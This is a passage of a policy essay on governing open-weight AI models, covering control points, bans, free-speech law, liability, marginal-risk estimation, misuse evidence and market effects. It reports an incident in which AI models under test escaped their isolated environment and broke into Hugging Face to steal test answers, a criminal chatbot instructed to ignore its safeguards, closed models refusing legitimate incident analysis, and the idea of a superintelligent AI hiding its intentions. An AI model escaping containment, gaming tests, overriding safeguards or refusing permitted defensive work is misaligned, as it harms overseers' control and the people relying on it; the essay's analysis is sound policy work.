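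Some harms also require a physical step that the law can control. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if making a biological weapon still requires synthetic DNA, special equipment or controlled materials, rules for their suppliers should work about equally well against users of open and closed models. A cyberattack has no such step, and the closest equivalent is fixing flaws in the targeted software, which helps against every attacker but depends on thousands of organisations installing the fixes.

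### The imagined case, party by party

In the imagined case, the model has been available for ten days when the test results arrive. The table shows what could still be done at each control point.

| Control point | Insurance firm | Careless amateur | Criminal group | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No effect on this model | No effect on this model | No effect on this model | Might limit how many copies it can run |
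| Developer, if it cooperates | Installs a corrected version | Loses the developer's own chatbot | Keeps the old version | Keeps the old version |
| Repositories | Stops downloading it | Probably gives up | Loses hours or days | No effect |
| Cloud companies | Stops using it | Has nowhere to run it | Lies about its purpose or goes abroad | Uses its own machines |
| Product builders | Gets an agent with limits | Gets limits in ready-made tools | Builds its own tools | Builds its own tools |
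| Law on users | Obeys | Obeys if he hears about it | Risks arrest in some countries | No effect |

The insurance firm is the easiest to stop and the least likely to do harm on purpose, though its agent could do damage by accident. The amateur's case is a better argument for acting after publication, because orders to repositories and cloud companies would probably stop him. He can't run a model of this size at home, and since he means no harm, he won't rent machines under a false name.

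That protection would not last, because small models soon match older large ones. If a small open model with the same ability appears in 2027 or 2028, the amateur can run it on his own computer without the cloud company. Control points that depend on expensive hardware are therefore temporary and have to be used while they still work.

The criminal group is harder to judge. It could have downloaded the weights on the first day, and it can afford ten chips. Cloud companies could still make its work slower and riskier by checking identities and cutting off customers whose machines attack others. But the group might sell access to less skilled criminals, much as ransomware gangs already rent out their software. One capable group that escapes the controls could then supply many people the controls would otherwise have stopped.

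If the test had come before the upload, and the developer's government had been willing to act, one order could have kept the model from all four, unless somebody stole it. The later control points can't do that, even in combination. The advantage would last only until another developer published a similar model, which on recent evidence might happen within months.

### MacCarthy and Peng on enforcement

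MacCarthy thinks safety tests need a penalty, and that the government should ban models that fail them. He quotes an opponent, the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights are "shared globally in minutes". Peng thinks an American ban would keep the weights from legitimate companies and researchers in the United States, while bad actors abroad would still download them.

MacCarthy answers that people make the same objection to gun bans, and that such bans have greatly improved public safety. Governments also forbid copyright infringement and images of child abuse, although some people ignore the law. He adds that bad actors would need either a repository like Hugging Face or servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach all of these. A banned model would circulate only illegally, and he expects ordinary companies to avoid it as they avoid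 stolen credit cards. He thinks the real gap is that the ban would not reach companies, customers and machines outside American jurisdiction. He would close it by cooperating with China on a narrow set of dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The comparisons with guns, copyright and images of child abuse support MacCarthy's argument to different degrees. Someone has to make and carry a gun, and copying one is much harder than copying a file. Copyright is closer to the case of weights, and the record industry's failure to stop file sharing supports Peng's argument. Images of child abuse are the best comparison for MacCarthy, because the ban has kept them off mainstream services and police in many countries, including China, help enforce it. But almost every government wants to suppress those images, which have no lawful use to weigh against the harm. A model that can attack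 networks can also help defend them, and governments disagree about which models are too dangerous.

Peng's claim is exaggerated in one respect. The weights of a very large model take hours to download on an ordinary connection and are useless without the chips to run them. He also seems to divide users into legitimate ones and capable bad actors, which leaves out careless amateurs and unskilled criminals. MacCarthy doesn't show that a ban would stop the people who most want a dangerous model. Stolen credit cards, for example, have a large underground market even though an insurance firm wouldn't want them.

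MacCarthy and Peng disagree mainly about whom a ban needs to stop, and less about what it could do. If most of the danger comes from carelessness, ordinary businesses and criminals with little skill, MacCarthy's imperfect ban could prevent a good deal of it. If most of it comes from a few capable groups and states, Peng is largely right. The answer may well differ between fraud, where many small offenders do the damage, and an attack on a power grid.

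A government that wanted such a ban would also have to define it. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. The law would need to specify whether it forbids publishing, hosting, downloading, possessing or using a model, and when an altered copy counts as the same model. The January 2025 rule on weights shows how awkward it can be to define altered copies. As the National Law Review describes it, a model derived from a published one became subject to control only if its maker added further training that used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, or more than a quarter of those used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. Removing a model's refusals takes a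 tiny fraction of that computation, so the rule did not cover a published model altered only in that way.

An American ban on an open model would probably push other countries away from American services. If an order to Hugging Face made a country's universities lose access to a model, that country's government would have a reason to support its own repository, and the next American order would then reach fewer people. Buytaert would accept a ban on a release only with clear evidence that it would reduce a catastrophic danger and not just move access to another country or website.

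### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what American governments can do at several of these control points. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections.

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption software as a kind of weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing system restrained this speech in advance without adequate safeguards. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its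 judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, but it sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

Both courts relied on the fact that people read source code. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights and learn the author's ideas from them, so weights are more like the machine code that a computer runs. The judges in Bernstein's case declined to say whether machine code was speech. But researchers do examine weights to learn how models work, and publishing them is one way scientists share results.

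Even if weights are speech, a government can sometimes restrict them because of what they do. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's function. A court following this approach would ask whether a rule about weights served an important interest and whether it restricted much more speech than necessary. A narrow rule against publishing models that fail a test for cyberattacks would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, much better than a ban on all open models or all Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models could also conflict with Americans having some right to receive foreign publications, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down a law restricting communist mail from abroad.

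In another case from 1965, about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out the safeguards that a licensing system for speech needs. The censor must decide quickly, and to forbid something it must go to court itself and get a prompt ruling. A licensing system like this for weights would give testers a short deadline and let the developer publish if they missed it. Meeting the deadline would be hard but perhaps not impossible, since American and British testers published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch. A longer assessment would find more, so a system that protected speech well would probably let some dangerous models through.

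Supporters of open models draw a practical lesson from the same history. Corgea's *The crypto wars are back*, a post by a software security company, argues that the controls on encryption collapsed because the mathematics was public, and that they mainly handicapped American companies. But encryption runs on any computer and mainly protects its users, while the largest models need scarce hardware and can harm others. The history is a good reason to be wary of controlling the weights, but it applies poorly to controls on chips or cloud services, where the First Amendment is also less of an obstacle.

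### How to divide liability

Courts can influence everyone who develops, modifies or uses an open model by deciding who pays for harm. Suppose a developer publishes a model after careless testing. A second person removes its refusals and uploads the modified version. A company then builds an agent on that version and gives it access to customers' accounts, and a fraudster tricks the agent into emptying them. The developer, the person who modified the model and the company could each have prevented the loss.

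Buytaert would divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. The developer would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, the product builder for the agent's permissions, and the user for deliberate misuse. He draws on his experience with Drupal, a project that isn't responsible when somebody uses its code to run a fraudulent website but has a duty to handle reports of security flaws properly.

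American negligence law would reach a similar result, though less predictably. A victim has to show that a party failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A later crime by someone else often relieves the earlier parties of responsibility, but it may not if they should have foreseen it. People routinely strip the refusals from open models, so a developer would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the crime. It could argue more plausibly that other models would have served the fraudster just as well. In Europe, a revised directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it might not cover a hobbyist's altered model but would cover a company's.

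In practice, victims sue people they can find who have money. The person who removed the model's refusals is probably anonymous, the fraudster may be abroad, and a foreign developer can ignore an American judgment if it has no property in the United States. That leaves the company that built the agent and the cloud company that hosted the model. Liability may be fair to the company that built the agent, since it chose the agent's permissions, but it is harder on a cloud company that only rented out machines. American officials have considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to an article in Lawfare. Such a rule would give hosts a strong reason to drop the models, even for customers who used them safely, unless it protected hosts that took reasonable precautions.

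Liability also depends on evidence. The developer of a closed model usually has records that a court can demand if the model contributes to harm. But if someone attacks a hospital with a private copy of an open model, the hospital may never learn which model the attacker used. In that case it can't sue the developer, even if the developer tested the model carelessly.

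## How much harm open release adds

Controls on repositories and cloud companies burden hospitals and insurance firms as well as criminals, so they are worth having only if they would prevent enough harm. Counting all the harm people do with open models would overstate how much the controls would prevent, because someone who writes scam emails with Kimi K3 might otherwise have written them with an older model, or without any model.

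### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added together. Both figures account for the models, other tools and defences people already have.

Suppose fraud would cost a country 500 million dollars next year without a new open model and 520 million with it. The marginal risk of releasing the model is 20 million, even if fraudsters use it to steal 200 million, because they would have stolen most of that anyway. If banks used the model to prevent more fraud than it made possible, the marginal risk would be negative. If another developer were going to publish an equally good model in five months regardless, the marginal risk would include only the extra fraud before then.

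By January 2025 there was broad agreement that this was the right way to judge openness, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the scientific evidence by experts from many countries. A year earlier, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, which they adapted from computer security. For scam emails tailored to a particular victim, the steps would go roughly like this:

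1. Identify the threat: who would send the emails, with what resources, and how a model would help them.
2. Establish how much of this fraud happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A filter may catch a scam equally well whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to anything new, perhaps with a filter that itself uses a model.
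6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left steps out or only partly completed them. One study had found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. The studies may have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

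Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps aren't a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because the steps leave out the benefits and can't cover harms nobody has thought of.

### The choice of baseline

The result depends heavily on the baseline, which is the situation the release is compared with. The figures in the table are invented and show units of expected harm per year from one kind of attack. The release and its consequences are the same in every row.

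| Baseline | Harm at the baseline | Harm after the release | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology of 2023 | 100 | 156 | 56 per cent |
| Today's closed models, with their safeguards | 120 | 156 | 30 per cent |
| Today's closed and open models | 150 | 156 | 4 per cent |

A critic could accurately quote the first row, and the developer the last. The last row is the most relevant to a decision about this one release, as long as the existing open models are about as useful to an attacker. A closed model with the same abilities isn't a full substitute, because its developer can refuse the attacker. However, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that such safeguards always work.

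OpenAI made a comparison like this before it released gpt-oss in 2025. It trained versions of the model for misuse, compared them with existing models, and reported that the misuse versions did not reach its threshold for high risk. Petropoulos and colleagues object that this kind of baseline is a "moving target". Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

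Developers of closed models also use competitors as a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did so in some form. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, but it promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere.

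This argument is less convincing for harms that grow with the number of users. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users starts giving bad advice about suicide, more people will die, even if some obscure model already gave the same advice. Williams and colleagues add that a regulator would hardly let an aviation company lower its safety measures just because a competitor had caused more deaths. An open model with weak safeguards could therefore do harm indirectly, by giving closed developers a reason to weaken theirs, and a full estimate of its marginal risk would include that harm.

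### How small increases add up

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) object in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a series of acceptable releases can produce an unacceptable total risk, even if every developer estimates marginal risk correctly. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each release a model that raises the existing risk by 5 per cent, which everyone considers acceptable. The increases compound, so the total risk ends up about 63 per cent higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each release also adds more risk than the one before. From a baseline of 100 units, the first adds 5 and the tenth adds nearly 8, though both are increases of 5 per cent.

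The increases don't have to compound. If the ten models are close substitutes, the first may add 5 per cent and the others almost nothing, because criminals who have one have little use for the rest. Defences can also improve between releases. If each release adds 5 per cent to the risk and defenders then cut it by 5 per cent, the risk after ten releases is about 2 per cent lower than at the start. The objection is strongest when each model can do something the last one couldn't and defenders are slow to respond.

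One remedy is to require developers to compare every model with a fixed baseline, the technology of 2023, so that they would see the total growing. With a limit of 25 per cent above that baseline, the fourth release in the example would still be acceptable, at about 22 per cent, but the fifth would not. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate such a baseline. The risk without language models is estimated first, from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and only then are the models added.

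A fixed baseline is useful for tracking total risk but can overstate how much a single release adds. If a very dangerous open model is already in circulation, an equally dangerous copy would be far above the 2023 baseline, but blocking it would prevent almost no harm. A developer could compare a new model with both the fixed baseline and the models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which comparison they are using and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

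Another remedy is to limit the total risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a limit is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to measure because the worst outcomes are rare and there is little past data. It could also be unfair, since a developer that arrives when the total is close to the limit has to hold back its model, even though earlier developers added most of the risk. No company can manage a total that depends on all the others, so a government or some common body would have to.

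Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), of Concordia AI and Z.ai, make a milder proposal in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They accept that small increases can compound, and want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated trend should change their threshold for release. But they also recommend lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier. As closed models improve, an ability that once called for intensive testing would get only lighter testing, even though it was just as dangerous, unless developers caught this in their periodic reviews.

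### Biology

The best experiment on whether language models help people do dangerous biology is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

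The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus in the cells. Participants received no protocol, and their only training was in safety and in how to use language models. They had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

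Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

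When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62, more than a doubling. Far fewer people finished than specialists had predicted, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. No developer is going to detect a 5 per cent increase when eight weeks in a laboratory with 153 people couldn't separate a modest hindrance from a doubling.

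The trial's results were reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. Those models were all closed, but the results are also relevant to open ones. GPT-5 became available to participants partway through, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 nearly matched it within half a year. With the classifiers off, participants got roughly as much help as they would have from such an open model, or a little more.

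The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. Those models are over a year newer, and better models may remove some of the participants' difficulties. For example, when people asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or tools that combine a model with automated laboratory equipment. But it made the work easier than a real attempt in one respect, because the laboratory and materials were already there.

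### Cyberattacks

Most documented attacks involving open models show little marginal risk. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team described malware called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28. On a victim's computer, the malware used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands for collecting information and documents. A competent hacker could have written those commands in minutes. The malware also accessed the model through Hugging Face's online service rather than a private copy.

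Criminals have also sold chatbots for writing scams and malware. The seller of the first well-known one, WormGPT, said in 2023 that it ran on the open model GPT-J. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two later products with the same name and found that one ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other on xAI's closed model Grok, with instructions to ignore its safeguards. Open and closed models seem to have been close substitutes for those customers.

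The most serious early case of AI-assisted hacking by people involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Anthropic could detect the attack because it hosts Claude. Attacks that use private copies of open models are harder to discover, so the list of known cases is bound to understate them by an unknown amount. The case therefore doesn't show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones.

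In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no case of criminals using one successfully. That judgement needs revisiting now that GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. Tests such as the one UK AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3 measure what a model can do, but estimating marginal risk also requires knowing how many of the attackers who use it couldn't have done the same damage without it.

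Running a model privately creates a risk of its own, because an organisation that switches from a hosted service to its own copy has to secure that copy itself. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models their owners have left exposed on the internet, then uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency.

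### Sexual imagery

The evidence of added harm is much stronger for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Before AI, people made such images with Photoshop, which took skill and time. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models changed this, because someone can fine-tune a model on photographs of a particular woman and share that model with people who have no skill. They cite several incidents from 2023 and call the marginal risk "considerable".

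Images of child sexual abuse are another documented harm. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, reported that users of one dark web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. It assessed about 11,000 of them and found nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. Offenders on the forum discussed using Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children.

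Closed services can cause this kind of harm too. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok to undress real women, and sometimes children, in huge numbers of images, and xAI restricted the feature only after regulators in several countries objected. Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion in 2022, cannot restrict the copies people have downloaded.

The models that make these images are small, and some run on a phone. Since this doesn't take a frontier model, a half-year delay in the spread of new abilities offers no protection. The next open image model may also have a low marginal risk because the old ones are still in use, but that would reflect how much harm earlier releases had already made possible. Kapoor and colleagues think it's too late to stop the general models from spreading, but that websites can still remove the images and the versions built to make them.

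### Attackers, defenders and the Hugging Face break-in

An open release gives the same model to attackers and defenders, and its effect depends partly on who gains more. In computer security, an attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But defenders have the source code and internal records of their own systems, and they can search a program for flaws before anyone else sees it. Kapoor and colleagues expected automated searching to favour defenders, assuming that defenders would invest in it and keep better access to the best tools.

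In July 2026 an attack on Hugging Face showed one way that assumption can fail. OpenAI (2026) was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. To measure their full ability, it had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual classifiers. The models were in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software for installing programs, then worked their way to a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

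The models entered by uploading a dataset rigged to run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. They then collected passwords and other credentials and, over a weekend, moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. The company had detected the attack through its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts.

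To investigate the attack, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company. It finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

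This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct defenders, and that an open model can be valuable in an emergency. The problem wasn't unique to Hugging Face. SC Media quotes a security specialist who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese model helped an American company recover from an attack by American models. If the United States had banned Chinese open models in June, Hugging Face would have had to find an alternative.

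The case is weaker evidence that open release helps defenders overall. GLM-5.2 sped up the investigation, but Hugging Face had detected the attack without it, and a slower analysis might have been enough. The company also had powerful chips and staff who could set up a model at short notice, which few hospitals or town councils have. Closed developers can also vet defenders and then give them what they need, as OpenAI did when it admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the attack. Vetted access has drawbacks in an emergency, because a company must have applied beforehand and must send its data to the developer. Hugging Face advises others to have their own model ready, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

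The attack is also weak evidence about the danger of open or closed release. The models were closed, but they were inside OpenAI with their safeguards down, and nobody had released them in that condition. The attack does show what models of that ability can do to a real company. Uren thinks open models will be able to do the same before long, but he opposes a ban on foreign open models because defenders need them.

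### Why biology may be different

A software company that finds a flaw can often fix it within days and send the fix to every customer at almost no cost, so access to a model that is good at finding flaws is clearly useful for defense. But discovering how to make a virus more infectious doesn't show a biologist how to protect people from it. A vaccine takes months to develop at best, and then factories have to make it and people have to agree to take it. Open access to such knowledge could easily help an attacker sooner than it helps a defender.

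Defenders also get more feedback about cyberattacks than about biological attacks. Criminals attack computers every day, so defenders soon learn which techniques work, and most attacks do limited damage. Biological attacks are so rare that a society may not find out how vulnerable it is until it suffers a very bad one.

Defenders in biology have some advantages, however. Rules for suppliers of materials and equipment can still stop an attacker, and the Hong trial suggests that practical skill remains an obstacle. Defenders can also prepare for many pathogens at once with better ventilation or early detection. And computer security is less favourable to defenders than the ideal case, because many organisations install fixes late or run software that nobody maintains. So an open model that is good at both hacking and virology could be beneficial in one field and harmful in the other, which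 is a reason to estimate its marginal risk separately for each.

Tse and colleagues argue that the same model may be acceptable in a society with strong defences and too dangerous in one without them. But a developer can't limit an open release to well-defended countries, so a threshold for open release would have to consider the countries least able to cope, where cheap open models may also do the most good.

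### Waiting for a first disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people worried about open models should say so but not campaign for a ban yet. He explained why in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, after more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed a letter supporting open models. His reasons are mainly political. He thinks people resent even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but demand drastic action once one has begun. In his view, campaigning early uses up goodwill and usually fails, so it makes sense only when waiting for the first warning would be too late.

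Alexander believes a takeover by superintelligent AI would meet that condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't think criminal hacking would, because although it might cause billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but reasons similarly about it. Most bioterrorists kill nobody, and before AI makes them a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective. An AI-assisted attack that killed two people would be enough to make governments panic and ban everything. In the meantime, people would keep the benefits of owning an AI that no company can restrict, and the defenders of open models would have a chance to prove him wrong.

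Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument to his position is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI goes from making attackers twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings, and the chance of no attempt depends heavily on how fast they happen. To illustrate with invented numbers, if serious attempts came once every two years on average and each doubling took three months, the chance of no attempt would be about one in three. If each doubling took one month, it would be about 69 per cent. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more common as well as more deadly. If they became four times as common, the chance in the faster case would fall to about 22 per cent, which is still a high chance of getting no warning if the next attempt could kill millions. He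 also replies that hacking alone would alarm governments in time, but they might respond by restricting hacking tools and not biological ones.

His historical examples are also a problem for his argument. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Covid-19 to show that governments react strongly after a disaster. They did, but the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and the pandemic killed millions. No smaller disaster had prompted an adequate response before either one.

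A warning also works only if people understand it. When Hugging Face first described its break-in, it didn't know whether the attacker had used a closed model or an open one. It found out because OpenAI recognised its own models and said so. If a criminal had used a private copy of an open model, the public might have had no reason to connect the attack with open release.

Even a quick, well-targeted ban couldn't recall the models that are already public. Alexander's plan therefore works only if none of them can cause a disaster much worse than the first. That is plausible for hacking, where defenders can fix flaws after an attack, but harder to rely on for biology.

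Some writers are more tolerant of open models than Alexander. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that others can stop the harm later on, including social media companies, security firms and suppliers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that open models at a certain level of ability reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because they allow more outside safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. If that is right, restricting them early could increase the risk that worries Alexander most. The post acknowledges that the calculation depends on difficult judgements about how much the safety research is worth.

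Supporters of open models have their own reason not to wait for a disaster. Petropoulos and colleagues, who value open release, fear that one major case of misuse could quickly turn the public against it. A government legislating in a panic might not distinguish between a model that can attack a power grid and one that helps a clinic translate its leaflets.

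## Whether open models spread economic and political power

On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a group of American technology companies released an open letter defending open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories that day, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google absent. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google has signed since. The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 organisations, but still not Anthropic.

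Besides expecting open weights to help defenders against cyberattacks, the signatories expect them to lower prices, bring in new firms, give customers control over their data and systems, help outside researchers, and make the economy less dependent on a few AI companies. The letter contains no data for these claims. Economists and computer scientists have studied most of them separately, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

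### Prices

Anyone with enough hardware can sell access to an open model, so hosts have to compete on price. The developer of a closed model can set the same price wherever customers buy it. Nagle and Yue found this difference in their 2025 study of the OpenRouter marketplace. Sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sold Claude Sonnet 4 at identical prices. In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

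Those averages mix strong models with weak ones. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models were still about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores.

It is harder to show that open models make closed ones cheaper. Nagle and Yue think open models probably do, but can't rule out other explanations. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* estimates that the price of a language model of given quality fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. That figure covers open and closed models together, and better chips and methods would have lowered prices anyway. Total bills may still rise, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

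Nagle and Yue also estimate that customers could have saved 24.8 billion dollars in 2025 by using open models more. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark, then calculated what customers would have saved by switching to it. These switches would have cut spending on OpenRouter by about 70 per cent. They applied that percentage to a market worth an estimated 35.1 billion dollars, although OpenRouter handles less than 1 per cent of it. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching and everything customers value apart from price and benchmark scores, such as reliability.

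Nagle and Yue estimated that users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more without them. This is a better guide to what open models were saving customers in 2025 than the earlier figure, which nobody actually saved. But it leaves out people who ran models on their own machines and any pressure open models put on the prices of closed ones.

Open models aren't always cheap, either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares prices from around the time of Kimi K3's launch. The last column of the table gives the cost of running each model on all the tests in Artificial Analysis's index, so it reflects both how many tokens a model uses and the price of each token.

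| Model | Weights | Dollars per million output tokens | Dollars to run all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 6.00 | 640 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 4.40 | 712 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 15.00 | 2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 30.00 | 3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 25.00 | 3,753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 50.00 | 5,631 |

Kimi K3 cost 29 per cent less to test than GPT-5.6 Sol and ran at about half the speed. The cheapest model in the table is closed. Competition between hosts could bring Kimi K3's price down, but Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to negotiate a commercial agreement first. If Moonshot gets the 30 per cent share of revenue it has asked for, hosts will be less able to undercut one another.

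### Entry by new firms

A start-up can build a product on an open model without paying to train one, and a hosting company can enter the market without developing a model. Demirer and colleagues counted the model developers and hosts on OpenRouter during 2025. The number of organisations offering their own models rose from 43 to 85, and hosts rose from 27 to 90. Most of the newcomers worked with open models, while the number of closed developers hardly changed. Some of the 85 had only modified another company's model, so the count overstates how many can train their own.

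Most of these firms were small. According to Nagle and Yue, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter in one week of September 2025, while DeepSeek's earned $76,000, the most of any open developer's.

Customers have moved towards open models since then. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July, even though their total use nearly tripled. Their share of revenue has probably fallen less. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that customers used open models for large volumes of cheap work but kept paying for closed models on more valuable tasks.

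Some of the competition would exist without open weights. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and customers were mainly choosing between their closed models. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of its 2024 report, warned that open weights could make a market look more competitive than it is if a few companies still control most of the computing power and skilled staff.

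NTIA expected open models to increase competition among firms that build products on models. An open model protects such a firm from a supplier that might cut off its access in order to compete with it. This is plausible, but the studies of OpenRouter don't measure it. Many start-ups signed the July letter, which suggests that they find open models useful, but some could presumably have managed with a cheap closed model.

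### Customer control

A company with its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house and decide when to change versions. If it uses an open model through a host instead, it can move to another host and keep the same model.

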